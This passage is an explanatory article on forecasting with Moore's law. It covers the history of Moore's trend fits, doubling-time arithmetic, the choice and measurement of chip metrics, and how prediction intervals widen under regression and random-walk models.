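# Forecasting with Moore's law: how uncertainty widens and how new chip data change the forecast

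## What Moore's law says, and how doubling times compound

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip makers Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel, published the first version in 1965. Forecasters extend the trend, sometimes decades ahead, to estimate how much computing power will exist and what it will cost. Some use these estimates to predict when artificial intelligence will reach a given level, since training an AI system takes a great deal of computing.

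The doubling rate in Moore's law is an observed pattern that no physical theory fixes. It has changed before, and a small error in the rate compounds into a large error in the forecast. A usable forecast therefore needs a range as well as a single number, and forecasters have to recompute both when new chips come out.

### Why more transistors made chips cheaper and faster

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and chips use billions of them to compute and to store data. In the early 1960s, engineers mostly built circuits by hand, wiring individual transistors, resistors, capacitors and diodes together on a board. To make an integrated circuit, the manufacturer instead forms all the components, and the metal connections between them, on one piece of silicon. Fairchild announced the first silicon integrated circuit, which had four transistors, in 1961, and by 1965 it was preparing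 one with about 64 components, according to Chris Mack's IEEE Spectrum article *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law*.

Many customers doubted that this could pay. Only 10 to 20 percent of the transistors that Fairchild made at the time worked, Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore’s Law at 40*, and critics multiplied the odds. If each of eight transistors has a 20 percent chance of working, they calculated, all eight work about three times in a million. This calculation wrongly assumes that failures are independent. Mack explains that a defect occupies a spot on the silicon and will often ruin close neighbours together, so two transistors side by side run about the same risk as one.

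In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) described how the cost per component depends on the number of components on a chip. For simple circuits, this cost falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of components, because the same piece of silicon in the same package holds more of them. Past a certain number, defects spoil so many circuits that the cost per component rises again. At any date, then, a particular number of components per chip minimizes the cost per component. Moore estimated this number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make. His law originally described the growth of this number, which can be well below the largest number that anyone could build on a chip.

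Shrinking the components reduced costs further. Manufacturers kept the price of finished silicon roughly constant for decades, at around a billion dollars an acre by Moore's estimate, so fitting twice as many transistors into the same area roughly halved the price of each. Over about 35 years, the average price of a transistor fell from about a dollar to one five-millionth of a dollar, according to figures from Moore's (2003) conference keynote.

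Smaller transistors also switch faster. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* that halving a transistor's dimensions and voltage, and adjusting the chemistry of the silicon to match, makes a circuit run twice as fast on a quarter of the power. The circuit also takes up a quarter of the area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. Under this rule, called Dennard scaling, manufacturers could fit more and faster transistors on a chip without making it harder to cool, until the rule stopped holding in the early 2000s.

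### The 1965 line and its first refit

In 1965 Moore had only five data points, from a single transistor in 1959 to a laboratory device with about 60 components. He plotted them on a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step up is a doubling, so a straight line means a constant growth rate. The points lay close to a line representing a doubling in the number of components every year. *Electronics* magazine had asked him to look ten years ahead, so he extended the line to 1975. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, which took him from about 64 components to 65,000. He saw no reason for the rate to change much in that time, though he called the longer term "a bit more uncertain".

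Moore's forecast was close. In 1975 Intel was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components, half as many as he had predicted. Growth from 64 to 32,000 components in ten years means the number doubled every 1.1 years.

That same year, Moore revised the law in a conference talk. This was in effect its first refit, meaning a new estimate of the trend after new data have come in. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) also split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Sixteen years of yearly doubling come to a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant removing unused space between components.

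Because the factors multiply, their doublings add: 4.3 from chip area, 5 from finer lines and 6.6 from cleverness, or about 16 in 16 years. Moore saw no reason for the first two to slow down soon. But he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because Intel was working on a type of memory called a charge-coupled device, or CCD, which already packed its components almost as tightly as they would go. Chip area and finer lines alone give 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore rounded the share of doublings from cleverness up from about 41% to half, "for simplicity's sake" as he later put it, and so arrived at a doubling every two years.

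The Computer History Museum's *1965* also attributes the lower rate to the newer data including more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. Moore's talk gives only the argument about cleverness. Under either explanation, the refit used information that was not in the old data points, which lay close to their line.

Moore got the slower growth rate about right but put the start of the slowdown five years too late. His data suggested that it should start at once, but he knew that Intel was developing denser CCD memories, so he predicted another five years of yearly doubling. "I knew too much," he wrote in 2006. The CCD memories failed as products because stray particles from the packaging could wipe out stored bits, and growth slowed immediately. Over five years, doubling every year gives a factor of 32, while doubling every two years gives 5.7. His projection for 1980 was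 therefore five to six times too high, and because he had the later growth rate about right, it stayed too high by about that factor in every later year.

A third figure, 18 months, also circulates as Moore's law. Moore denied in 2003 that he had ever said it. He attributed it to his Intel colleague David House, who was estimating processor performance, not the number of components. Doubling times also differed by type of chip. Mack notes that memory chips for a time doubled their transistor counts about every 18 months, while logic chips such as microprocessors took about two years.

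### A regularity that became a target

Intel's *Press Kit* states that Moore's law began as an empirical observation, not a scientific law, and became "a target for Intel and its competitors". Moore described how this steepened the trend. For many years, companies introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years, each with twice the density of the last. Once they recognised the pattern, they began to introduce one every two years to get ahead of one another.

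The coordination was partly deliberate. According to Lécuyer (2020), *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Intel could keep to the curve only if other firms delivered materials and machines in time. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law across the industry and set up the national and international technology roadmaps. Because hundreds of firms were planning for the same dates, a forecaster has some reason to expect a steadier series than separate inventions would produce. But decades in which companies could afford to chase the target are weak evidence about what happens once they cannot. Mollick (2006) was sceptical even about the good years. He found it odd that the industry praised the law as a "stable ruler" given its actual performance, since Moore had changed the rate after only ten years.

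### Doubling-time arithmetic

If a quantity doubles every *T* years, then over *t* years it grows by

growth factor = 2^(*t* / *T*)

Ten years at a two-year doubling time, for example, give 2^5, or 32. Forecasters state the same rate in several other ways, and each converts directly from the doubling time:

- yearly growth = 2^(1/*T*) − 1
- drift = ln 2 / *T*, or about 0.693 / *T*
- orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ 2 / *T*, or about 0.301 / *T*

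Drift is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the quantity. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Drift is the easiest of these measures to calculate with because yearly changes in a logarithm add up, though it looks the least intuitive.

| Doubling time | Yearly growth | Drift | OOM per year | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 0.693 | 0.301 | about 1,050,000× |
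| 1.5 years | 59% | 0.462 | 0.201 | about 10,300× |
| 2 years | 41% | 0.347 | 0.151 | 1,024× |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 0.277 | 0.120 | 256× |
| 3 years | 26% | 0.231 | 0.100 | about 102× |

The doubling time between two observations is the number of years between them divided by the number of doublings. Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* puts the average microprocessor at 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. That is an increase of about 25 million times, or 24.6 doublings, in 50 years, which gives a doubling time of 2.03 years.

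Two end points are enough here only because they are so far apart. If the 2021 figure had been half as large, the estimated doubling time would have barely changed, to 2.12 years. Over a ten-year record with five doublings, halving the last figure would raise the estimate from 2 years to 2.5. Estimates from short records are therefore less reliable, which matters when looking for a new trend in the last few chips.

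The last column of the table shows why. A two-year doubling time gives growth of about 1,000 times over 20 years, and a three-year doubling time gives about 100 times. Both rates would seem fast at the time, but the forecasts differ by a factor of ten. Even using 2.1 years instead of 2.0 lowers the 20-year result by more than a quarter. An error in the starting level matters less because it doesn't compound. If today's count is off by a factor of two, the forecast is off by a factor of two at every date. When the rate is wrong, the forecast error on the logarithmic scale equals the error in the drift times the number of years, so it doubles when the horizon doubles.

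Confusing the two rates also makes forecasts of dates wrong. Growth of 1,000 times takes 20 years at the faster rate and 30 at the slower one, so the forecast date would be off by ten years.

### Point forecasts and prediction intervals

A point forecast is a single number, such as "1,000 times as many transistors in 20 years". A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, such as "an 80 percent chance of between 250 and 4,000 times as many" (the figures are illustrative). If a forecaster's 80 percent intervals are sound, about eight in ten will contain the true value.

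Moore's story about a 1964 conference shows the problem with forecasts that give no range. One executive forecast that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year, a second that a single silicon wafer would hold 250,000 of them, and a third that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year and spend $30,000 making them. Moore thought the first speaker was the most perceptive and the second was ridiculous, but the industry later reached 250,000 gates per wafer and made far more than 750 million gates a year. As Moore retold them, none of the forecasts came with a range, so listeners could judge them only by the speaker's reputation. The textbook section *Prediction intervals* says that point forecasts without intervals "can be of almost no value".

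The forecast interval for a quantity that grows exponentially is usually lopsided in ordinary numbers. The illustrative range above runs from a quarter of the point forecast to four times it, and these limits are equally far from the forecast on a logarithmic scale. At a steady rate, growth of 4,000 times in 20 years means a doubling every 1.7 years, and growth of 250 times means one every 2.5 years. The quantity would then reach a thousand times its current level between about 17 and 25 years from now, which is up to 3 years earlier or 5 years later than the point forecast of 20 years.

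A prediction interval has to account for uncertainty in the average rate, which past data leave somewhat uncertain, and for future variation around that average. Most methods leave out the uncertainty about whether the model is right. They calculate the range as if the model were correct, as the statistics blog Free Range Statistics noted in *Forecast Combination* (2016). As a result, the true value falls outside the range more often than it should. For example, by 1975 Moore's data had followed the yearly doubling so closely that a line fitted through them would have had a narrow interval, but the slope changed that year.

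## Choosing the quantity to forecast and assembling its record

A trend line and its prediction interval assume that every point in the record measures the same quantity. Records of Moore's law often break this assumption because people use the name for at least six quantities, which are relevant to different questions and have grown at different rates.

| Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
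| Transistors per chip | How complex a chip can a manufacturer sell? |
| Transistor density (transistors per square millimetre) | How tightly can a manufacturer pack transistors? |
| Cost per transistor | Does shrinking still make circuits cheaper? |
| Processor speed, often in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) | How fast can one chip calculate? |
| Speed per dollar, or price-performance | How much computing will a budget buy? |
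| Speed per watt | How much computing will a power supply support? |

Transistors per chip equals density times chip area, so a manufacturer can raise the count just by making larger chips. Cost per transistor also depends on more than density. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, splits it into two factors:

cost per transistor = (processing cost / area of working silicon) × (area / transistor)

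If the cost of a square millimetre stays constant and new manufacturing technology halves the area per transistor every three years, the cost per transistor falls by 21 percent a year. Halving the area every two years gives 29 percent. TSMC, a contract chip maker, argued in its 2019 blog post *Moore's Law is not Dead* that the law "is about density" and that a chip's cost is proportional to its area. But higher density lowers the cost per transistor proportionally only if a square millimetre costs the same on every process. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025), the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson says that the cost of wafer area is now rising faster than density. If area costs rose by 40 percent and density by 30 percent, for example, each transistor would cost 8 percent more, so the cost trend would have reversed while the density trend continued.

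Microprocessor speed stopped keeping pace with density after the 1990s. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) report in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that Intel introduced a new manufacturing generation about every 1.9 years from 1994 to 2014, each roughly halving the area of a component. Benchmark speed grew by 60 percent a year in the 1990s but by only 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, so its doubling time rose from 1.5 years to 2.7. Because heat had stopped Intel from raising clock speeds, the company put several processor cores on each chip, which turned extra transistors into speed less effectively.

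The right quantity to forecast depends on how the forecast will be used. Someone estimating how much AI training a billion dollars will buy needs speed per dollar, while someone planning a data centre with a fixed electricity supply is better off with speed per watt. Transistor density is only an indirect measure of either.

### Tuomi's criticism and Kurzweil's reply

A forecaster who picks the quantity after seeing the data can make almost any trend look steady. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi argued that this had happened to Moore's law. By 1975 Moore was plotting the most complex chips instead of those with the cheapest components, and in a 1979 article he showed most of Intel's chips one to three orders of magnitude below the trend line. Later writers applied the law to the processing power of a chip, then to the power of whole computers, then to the price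 of computing, usually with a doubling or halving time of 18 months.

Tuomi also found inconsistent component counts in Moore's 1975 talk. Moore plotted the newest chip at about 32,000 components but explained the growth as if the chip had 64,000. This doubled the factor left over for "cleverness", from 50 to 100.

Tuomi tested the 18-month version of Moore's law on Intel's processors, and it failed badly. Starting from the first microprocessor in 1971, it predicts about 1.4 billion more transistors than the 42 million the Pentium 4 had in 2000. The two-year version predicts only about 10 million too many. The actual count was therefore about a fifth below the forecast after 29 years, which is a good result for such a simple rule.

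Tuomi miscalculated how quickly computer prices halved. He cited estimates that desktop computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent a year in the early 1990s and 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999. He converted these rates to halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months, but those are the doubling times for *rises* of 18, 34 and 41 percent. A price that falls by 41 percent a year keeps 59 percent of its value, so it halves in ln 2 / −ln 0.59 = 1.31 years, or 16 months. The other two halving times should be 42 and 20 months. Prices in the late 1990s therefore fell slightly faster than the 18-month halving time in the slogan. Tuomi was still right that no single rate held throughout, and the estimates he cited conflicted. According to another of them, prices fell by 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, which means halving every 45 months.

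The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil replied that exponential growth in computing does not depend on transistor counts. He preferred to track computation per dollar, which by his account had grown exponentially since long before the integrated circuit, through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. This answers the charge that the growth was an illusion, but by changing the quantity, which was Tuomi's complaint. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) even treats the changing definition as a strength, since a "fluid idea" cannot end, but a law that can always be redefined cannot fail a test either. Kurzweil's measure is reasonable to forecast, provided the forecaster chooses it in advance and keeps to it when new data fall short of the forecast.

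### Measuring transistor density

Transistor density differs between the parts of a chip. Logic circuits do the calculating, and SRAM is fast on-chip memory whose transistors sit in a regular grid that packs more closely. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, a 2020 IEEE Spectrum article, Samuel Moore reported an SRAM array with the equivalent of 286 million transistors per square millimetre on TSMC's 5-nanometre process (N5). That is about twice the density of logic on the same process. The two densities have also grown at different rates. SRAM cells barely shrank between N5 and TSMC's later N3 process, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC N3 Nodes Show SRAM Scaling is Hitting the Wall*.

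Some density figures are for a mix of circuit types. AnandTech's *TSMC* (2024) describes TSMC's "mixed" chip as 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits. Suppose these are shares of area, and a new process doubles logic density but doesn't change SRAM or analog density. The chip shrinks to 25 + 30 + 20 = 75 percent of its old area, so its density rises by a third. A forecaster could therefore record the same advance as a factor of 2 in a logic series, 1.33 in a mixed-chip series, or 1 in an SRAM or analog series.

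For logic alone, many analysts use a formula promoted by Mark Bohr of Intel. It takes a weighted average of two standard circuits, a small gate with 4 transistors and a larger storage cell with about 32:

density = 0.6 × (4 / gate area) + 0.4 × (32 / storage cell area)

Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* calculated transistor density from microscope images of an Apple chip made on N5. The rows of circuits were 210 nanometres high, and the transistor gates were 51 nanometres apart. The small logic gate is three gate spacings wide and the storage cell is 19, which gives densities of 124.5 and 157.3 million transistors per square millimetre, respectively, and a weighted average of 137.6 million.

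By Bohr's formula, transistor density improved 1.52-fold from TSMC's N7 process to its N5 process, less than the 1.8-fold TSMC claimed. TSMC's ratio came from laying out the same Arm processor core on both processes, and designers can trade area for speed in such a layout. Analysts had multiplied N7's density by 1.8 to get about 171 million transistors per square millimeter for N5, and much of the industry assumed that figure for years. Apple's first chips on the two processes came out two years apart, so the claimed improvement implies a doubling time of 2.4 years, while the measured one implies 3.3 years.

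The transistor count of a finished chip provides a check on the measured logic density. Apple's A14, the first N5 chip, has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 square millimetres, or 134 million per square millimetre, which is close to the measured figure. But whole-chip counts depend on the design. N5 also offers larger, faster circuits with about 92 million transistors per square millimetre, and Angstronomics puts the average density of Nvidia's H100, an AI processor, near that figure. A series that switched from phone chips to AI processors would therefore drop by about a third even if manufacturing did not change.

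A process node's name cannot replace these measurements. A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, such as N7 or N5, and until the mid-1990s its name matched both the length of the transistor's gate and half the spacing of the metal wires. Manufacturers then shrank gates faster than other features, so the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates. Later they improved transistors in ways that did not require shorter gates, but the numbers in node names kept falling. By 2011, Intel's 22-nanometre node had 26-nanometre gates. If the names N7 and N5 gave actual lengths, density would have risen by a factor of (7/5)², or 1.96, between the two nodes, but the measured factor was 1.52.

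A better physical series is the product of two real distances, from one gate to the next and from one wire to the next. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* takes this product as the smallest possible area of a transistor and finds that density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002.

### Which chips to include and how to date them

Record-setting chips show what manufacturers can do, while a sample of all chips shows what they usually sell. Transistor counts can grow at very different rates in the two groups. Intel's headline processors from 1971 to 2000 doubled their transistor counts about every two years. When Tuomi plotted all of Intel's processors up to the late 1990s, he found that counts doubled in about 22 months during the first decade, then in 33 months, and in 54 months for the Pentium families. His sample included cheap and mobile versions, which would hold down the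 later averages.

The parts included on a processor chip can also change. In 1998 Intel moved extra memory onto its Celeron processor, and the transistor count jumped from 7.5 million to 19 million within months. The higher count was accurate, but much of the increase came from memory that other processors kept on separate chips.

Dates need the same care, because a chip's date depends on which stage is recorded. A 16-kilobit memory chip dates from 1976 by first availability and from 1983 by peak shipments. The industry roadmap that Tuomi consulted listed a one-gigabit memory chip as demonstrated in 1997, introduced in 1999 and due for volume production in 2003. Any of these stages will do if the forecaster uses it throughout. Suppose that a quantity doubles every two years over a 20-year record and that volume production follows demonstration by six years. Dating the first chip by production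 and the last by demonstration shortens the apparent record to 14 years, so the ten doublings seem to take 1.4 years each. Manufacturers' own lists can mix stages. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* gives a volume production date for the N4X process but a date for risk production, an earlier stage, for N4C.

### Measuring processor speed and price

Rated speed is a theoretical peak that assumes every arithmetic unit completes an operation on every clock tick. In real programs, units often sit idle while waiting for data. Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card, released in 2020, runs games about 1.65 times as fast as the 2018 RTX 2080, but its rated 32-bit speed is 2.96 times as high.

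The rating rose so much because Nvidia changed the arithmetic units, as TechSpot's *GeForce RTX 3080* describes. In each block of the older chip, one path handled floating-point numbers and another handled only integers. In the new chip, the second path can handle either, which doubles the peak floating-point rate. But when a game needs integer arithmetic, the second path can't be used for floating-point work.

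| Measure | RTX 3080 relative to RTX 2080 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.96 | 1.3 years |
| Transistors | 2.06 | 1.9 years |
| Compute benchmark | 1.82 | 2.3 years |
| Speed in games | 1.65 | 2.8 years |

The compute benchmark comes from PassMark, which collects test results from users' machines. Discrepancies between performance figures matter less over a long record. The rated figure and the games figure differ by 0.84 doublings, which over 20 years would change an estimated doubling time only from 2 years to 1.85.

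Measures of improvement differ further when speed is divided by power or price. Jon Peddie Research's *Testing Nvidia RTX 3080* compared the RTX 3080 with the RTX 2080 Super, an improved version of its predecessor. With AI-assisted rendering off, the RTX 3080 was 1.59 times as fast, but it used 320 watts instead of 250, so its speed per watt was only 1.24 times as high. It was also cheaper, at $699 instead of $789, so its speed per dollar was 1.79 times as high. Nvidia had advertised nearly double the performance per watt, but Kotaku Australia pointed out that this figure was for a power level at which the cards do not normally run.

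Launch prices are easy to find and stay fixed, but buyers often pay a different price. The RTX 3080 launched at about $700. PassMark's *GeForce RTX 3080 vs GeForce RTX 5080* listed it at $1,189 in December 2025, and PassMark's *GeForce RTX 3080 vs GeForce RTX 4080* listed it at $670 in May 2026. Its speed per dollar rose 77 percent in about five months, although the card hadn't changed. Street prices suit a question about what buyers can afford now, but in a record of technical progress they also reflect shortages and resale markets.

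Measured speed also depends on the number format. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers need less circuitry and data movement but are less precise. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, reports that doubling time for the 16-bit speed of AI hardware and a similar trend at 32 bits. If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, a ten-year series that starts with 32-bit ratings and ends with 8-bit ones gains two extra doublings, which shortens its doubling time from 2.3 years to 1.6. AI developers benefit from switching to shorter numbers, but they cannot keep halving the bits, so a forecaster should not extrapolate that part of the growth.

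### How measurement errors become false volatility and false breaks

Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in a quantity's logarithm around their average. Random measurement errors inflate it. An error in one year's figure distorts two changes, the one into that year and the one out of it. If the true volatility is σ and the independent errors have a standard deviation of *s*, then

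observed volatility = √(σ² + 2*s*²)

With σ and *s* both at 0.10, the observed volatility is 0.17. A large measured rise also tends to be followed by a small one, because the error that inflated the first drops out. Measurement errors do not build up from year to year as real shocks to progress may, so a method that treats every fluctuation as a lasting shock will make long-range intervals too wide.

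Errors that grow in one direction are harder to spot because they look like a structural break, a lasting change in the trend's rate. The US government's producer price index for microprocessors fell by only 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013, which halves the price every 11 years. The index that Byrne and colleagues prefer fell by 42 percent a year, which halves it every 15 months.

Byrne and colleagues attribute the gap to Intel's price lists. The official index compares each model's price with the same model's earlier price, so it falls only if old chips get cheaper as better ones arrive. Intel cut the list price of every desktop model from 2000 and 2001 within a year of introducing it, but did so for only about 20 percent of the models introduced after 2009. Nobody outside the company knows whether the prices customers paid had also stopped falling. Byrne and colleagues avoided the problem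 by estimating how price relates to benchmark speed among recently introduced chips.

Flamm disagrees about the result. He found that the decline in both list and retail prices for Intel processors slowed markedly, with similar slowdowns for memory and contract-made chips. He thinks the 42 percent figure probably reflects missing variables, because some features of a chip affect its production cost, and so its price, even if a benchmark score captures everything that buyers want. The slowdown may well be real, but the 6 percent figure is hard to defend. The average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of slowing near the end. Because the chips also got faster, the price of a given speed must have fallen by more than that.

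### A checklist for a usable series

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) is a good model because it states its choices: peak 32-bit speed, purchase price without running costs, 2024 dollars, and only processors that developers used for large AI models or that manufacturers designed for machine learning. Before fitting a trend, a forecaster should:

- choose the quantity from the question, before seeing which series gives the smoothest line
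- keep one type of circuit, or one number format and one kind of speed, throughout
- prefer measurements of shipped chips, and label manufacturers' claims as claims
- fix a rule for which chips to include and which stage of a chip's life sets its date
- use one kind of price and adjust it for inflation
- if a definition has to change, measure at least one chip both ways and rescale the older figures
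- save each version of the data, so that later refits can separate new chips from revised old figures

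## Fitting the trend and computing how its uncertainty widens

Once the record is consistent, the forecaster fits a growth rate to it and extends that rate into the future. The points never lie exactly on a line, so the forecaster also has to decide whether deviations from it are temporary or lasting. Suppose this year's chips are 20 percent better than the trend predicted. Progress may soon return to the old line, or the industry may keep the gain and grow at the usual rate from the higher level. These two assumptions often give similar central forecasts, but their prediction intervals differ greatly at long horizons.

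### Temporary deviations and lasting shocks

Forecasters have usually applied Moore's law with trend-line regression, which treats deviations as temporary. They take *y*, the natural logarithm of the quantity, and find the straight line that minimizes the squared distances to the data points:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(0) + μ*t* + *e*(*t*)

Here μ is the drift and *e*(*t*) is the deviation in year *t*, which has no effect on later years. In the alternative model, a random walk with drift, each year's value starts from the previous year's value:

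*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

The shock *n*(*t*) has a standard deviation of *K*, the volatility. Adding up the changes since year 0 gives

*y*(*t*) = *y*(0) + μ*t* + *n*(1) + *n*(2) + … + *n*(*t*)

As Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?*, this matches the regression equation except for the last term, which is a single deviation in the regression but the sum of every shock so far in the random walk.

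SMU's teaching note *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models* compares 100 simulated points from each model. Both series rise by an average of 1 per step, and their shocks have a standard deviation of 2. The regression series crosses its line constantly, while the random walk stays on one side for long stretches. If the forecaster knows the slope exactly, the 95 percent band for the regression extends 1.96 × 2, or 3.9, either side of the forecast at every horizon. The random walk's band also extends 3.9 at one step, but grows to 20 after 25 steps and 39 after 100. It widens because the variances of independent shocks add up, so the sum of τ shocks has τ times the variance of one shock and √τ times its standard deviation.

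The forecaster has to estimate the slope, which makes the regression band widen a little as the forecast extends further ahead. By the standard regression formula, a band fitted to 38 yearly points is about 10 percent wider at 20 years ahead than at one year, on the logarithmic scale. The band for a random walk fitted to the same number of points is about 5.5 times as wide at 20 years as at one year.

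The central forecasts from regression and from a random walk also start at different values. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, explains that a regression line passes through the average of all the data and hardly moves when a new point arrives, whereas a random-walk forecast always starts from the latest value. The difference is large when recent data lie far from the line. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used a regression line to forecast the cost of solar electricity. Costs had risen for a few years, so the last data point lay well above the line, and the forecast dropped sharply in its first year to return to it.

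### Evidence for the random walk

Nagy and colleagues also tested regression forecasts by hindcasting. They fitted the trend to the data available at past dates and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened. Across 62 technologies, the errors grew with the forecast horizon. For solar electricity, their error model, using data ending in 2009, gave a typical error of a factor of 2 in 2020 and about 5 in 2030. On a logarithmic scale, the error more than doubles over those ten years, whereas the standard regression formula would widen the band by only about 8 percent.

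Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk also forecasts more accurately on average, especially at short horizons. Statistical tests for whether shocks last would be more direct, but most technology records have only 15 or 20 points, too few for these tests to work well. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) ran related checks on regressions of cost against cumulative production (Wright's law) instead of time. In about half of the technologies, they found signs that the regression might be spurious, meaning that two drifting series could look related by chance. Working with yearly changes seemed safer, though they described their tests as less than rigorous.

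The random walk is also an approximation, because it treats every shock as permanent even though measurement errors are temporary. Only hindcasts can show whether its prediction intervals are the right width.

### Deriving the forecast error

Suppose the record contains *m* yearly changes, and so *m* + 1 yearly values. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average change:

estimated drift = [*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − *m*)] / *m*

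The values in between cancel out, so the estimate depends only on the first and last points. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster starts from the latest value and adds the estimated drift τ times:

forecast = *y*(*t*) + τ × estimated drift

The actual value will equal the latest value, plus τ times the true drift, plus the shocks of the next τ years. Subtracting the forecast from it leaves two sources of error:

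error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of τ future shocks

Each future shock has a variance of *K*², so together they contribute *K*²τ. The estimated drift is an average of *m* changes, each with a variance of *K*², and the variance of such an average is *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies the error in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². This contributes *K*²τ²/*m*. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the two variances add:

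variance of the error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

With 37 yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the future shocks contribute 10 to the sum in brackets and the uncertain drift contributes 2.7. The contributions are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. A forecaster who extrapolates five yearly changes for 20 years gets 20 from the shocks and 80 from the drift, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the trend. The interval widens roughly with the square root of time at short horizons and almost in proportion to time at horizons much longer than the record.

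Because the drift depends only on the first and last figures, an error in the latest figure changes both the starting level of the forecast and its slope. If the latest figure is 10 percent too high, a ten-year forecast is about 33 percent too high when the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, and about 13 percent too high when it is estimated from 37.

The forecaster still needs a value for *K*, and estimates it from how far the yearly changes spread around their average:

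estimated *K*² = sum of (yearly change − estimated drift)² / (*m* − 1)

This estimate also depends on which years the forecaster includes. Nau forecast the dollar-euro exchange rate four weeks ahead in August 2009. Ten years of data gave a 95 percent interval from 1.350 to 1.486. With data only from 2008 on, which included the financial crisis, the interval was about 65 percent wider.

### Correcting for a short record

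In a normal distribution, 95 percent of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Multiplying the estimated *K* by 1.96 ignores the uncertainty in *K* itself. The changes in a short record may be unusually steady by chance, which would make the interval too narrow.

The usual remedy is Student's *t* distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal distribution and approaches it as the record gets longer. Farmer and Lafond show that the error divided by its estimated standard deviation follows this distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. With five yearly changes, the multiplier for a 95 percent interval rises from 1.96 to 2.78, which makes the interval 42 percent wider on the logarithmic scale. With 37 changes, the multiplier is 2.03, so the correction makes little difference.

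The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*², rises by a related amount:

expected (error / estimated *K*)² = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first factor is 2 for five changes and 1.06 for 37 changes. It is infinite for three changes, so this measure of error needs at least four changes, or five yearly values.

### Shocks that carry over into the next year

So far, the derivation has assumed that each year's shock is independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond found that a good year for a technology tended to precede another good one. To allow for this, they let part of each shock arrive a year late:

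*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1) = μ + *v*(*t*) + θ*v*(*t* − 1)

The parameter θ sets the size of the delayed part. If θ is 0.63, a shock that raises this year's value by 10 percent on the logarithmic scale raises next year's by another 6.3 percent. The correlation between successive yearly changes is θ/(1 + θ²), which is 0.45 in this example. The volatility *K* is still the standard deviation of the yearly changes, so *K*² = (1 + θ²)σ², where σ is the standard deviation of *v*.

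The error in a forecast is again a sum of independent shocks, but their weights now depend on when they occur.

| Shock | How many | Weight in the error |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the first recorded change | 1 | −τθ/*m* |
| Years in the record, except the latest | *m* − 1 | −τ(1 + θ)/*m* |
| Latest year | 1 | θ − τ/*m* |
| Future years, except the last | τ − 1 | 1 + θ |
| Last year of the forecast | 1 | 1 |

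Past shocks have negative weights because they distort the estimated drift. The latest shock does this as well, but its delayed part also arrives in the first year of the forecast. The shock in the final year has a weight of only 1 because its delayed part arrives after the forecast date. Squaring the weights, multiplying by the number of shocks and adding gives

variance = *K*²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(*m* − 1)/*m*)(τ + τ²/*m*) − 2θ]

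When θ is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. As a shortcut for long records and long horizons, Lafond and colleagues multiply the earlier variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). For θ = 0.63 this factor is 1.90, so the interval is about 38 percent wider on the logarithmic scale. Delayed shocks make almost no difference one year ahead, because little of their extra effect has arrived by then.

Farmer and Lafond tried using θ to improve the central forecast, since the year after a good one is likely to be above average. This reduced the squared error by only a few percent one year ahead, and by less at longer horizons, so they kept the simple central forecast and used θ only to set the width of the interval.

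### Testing the intervals on 53 technologies

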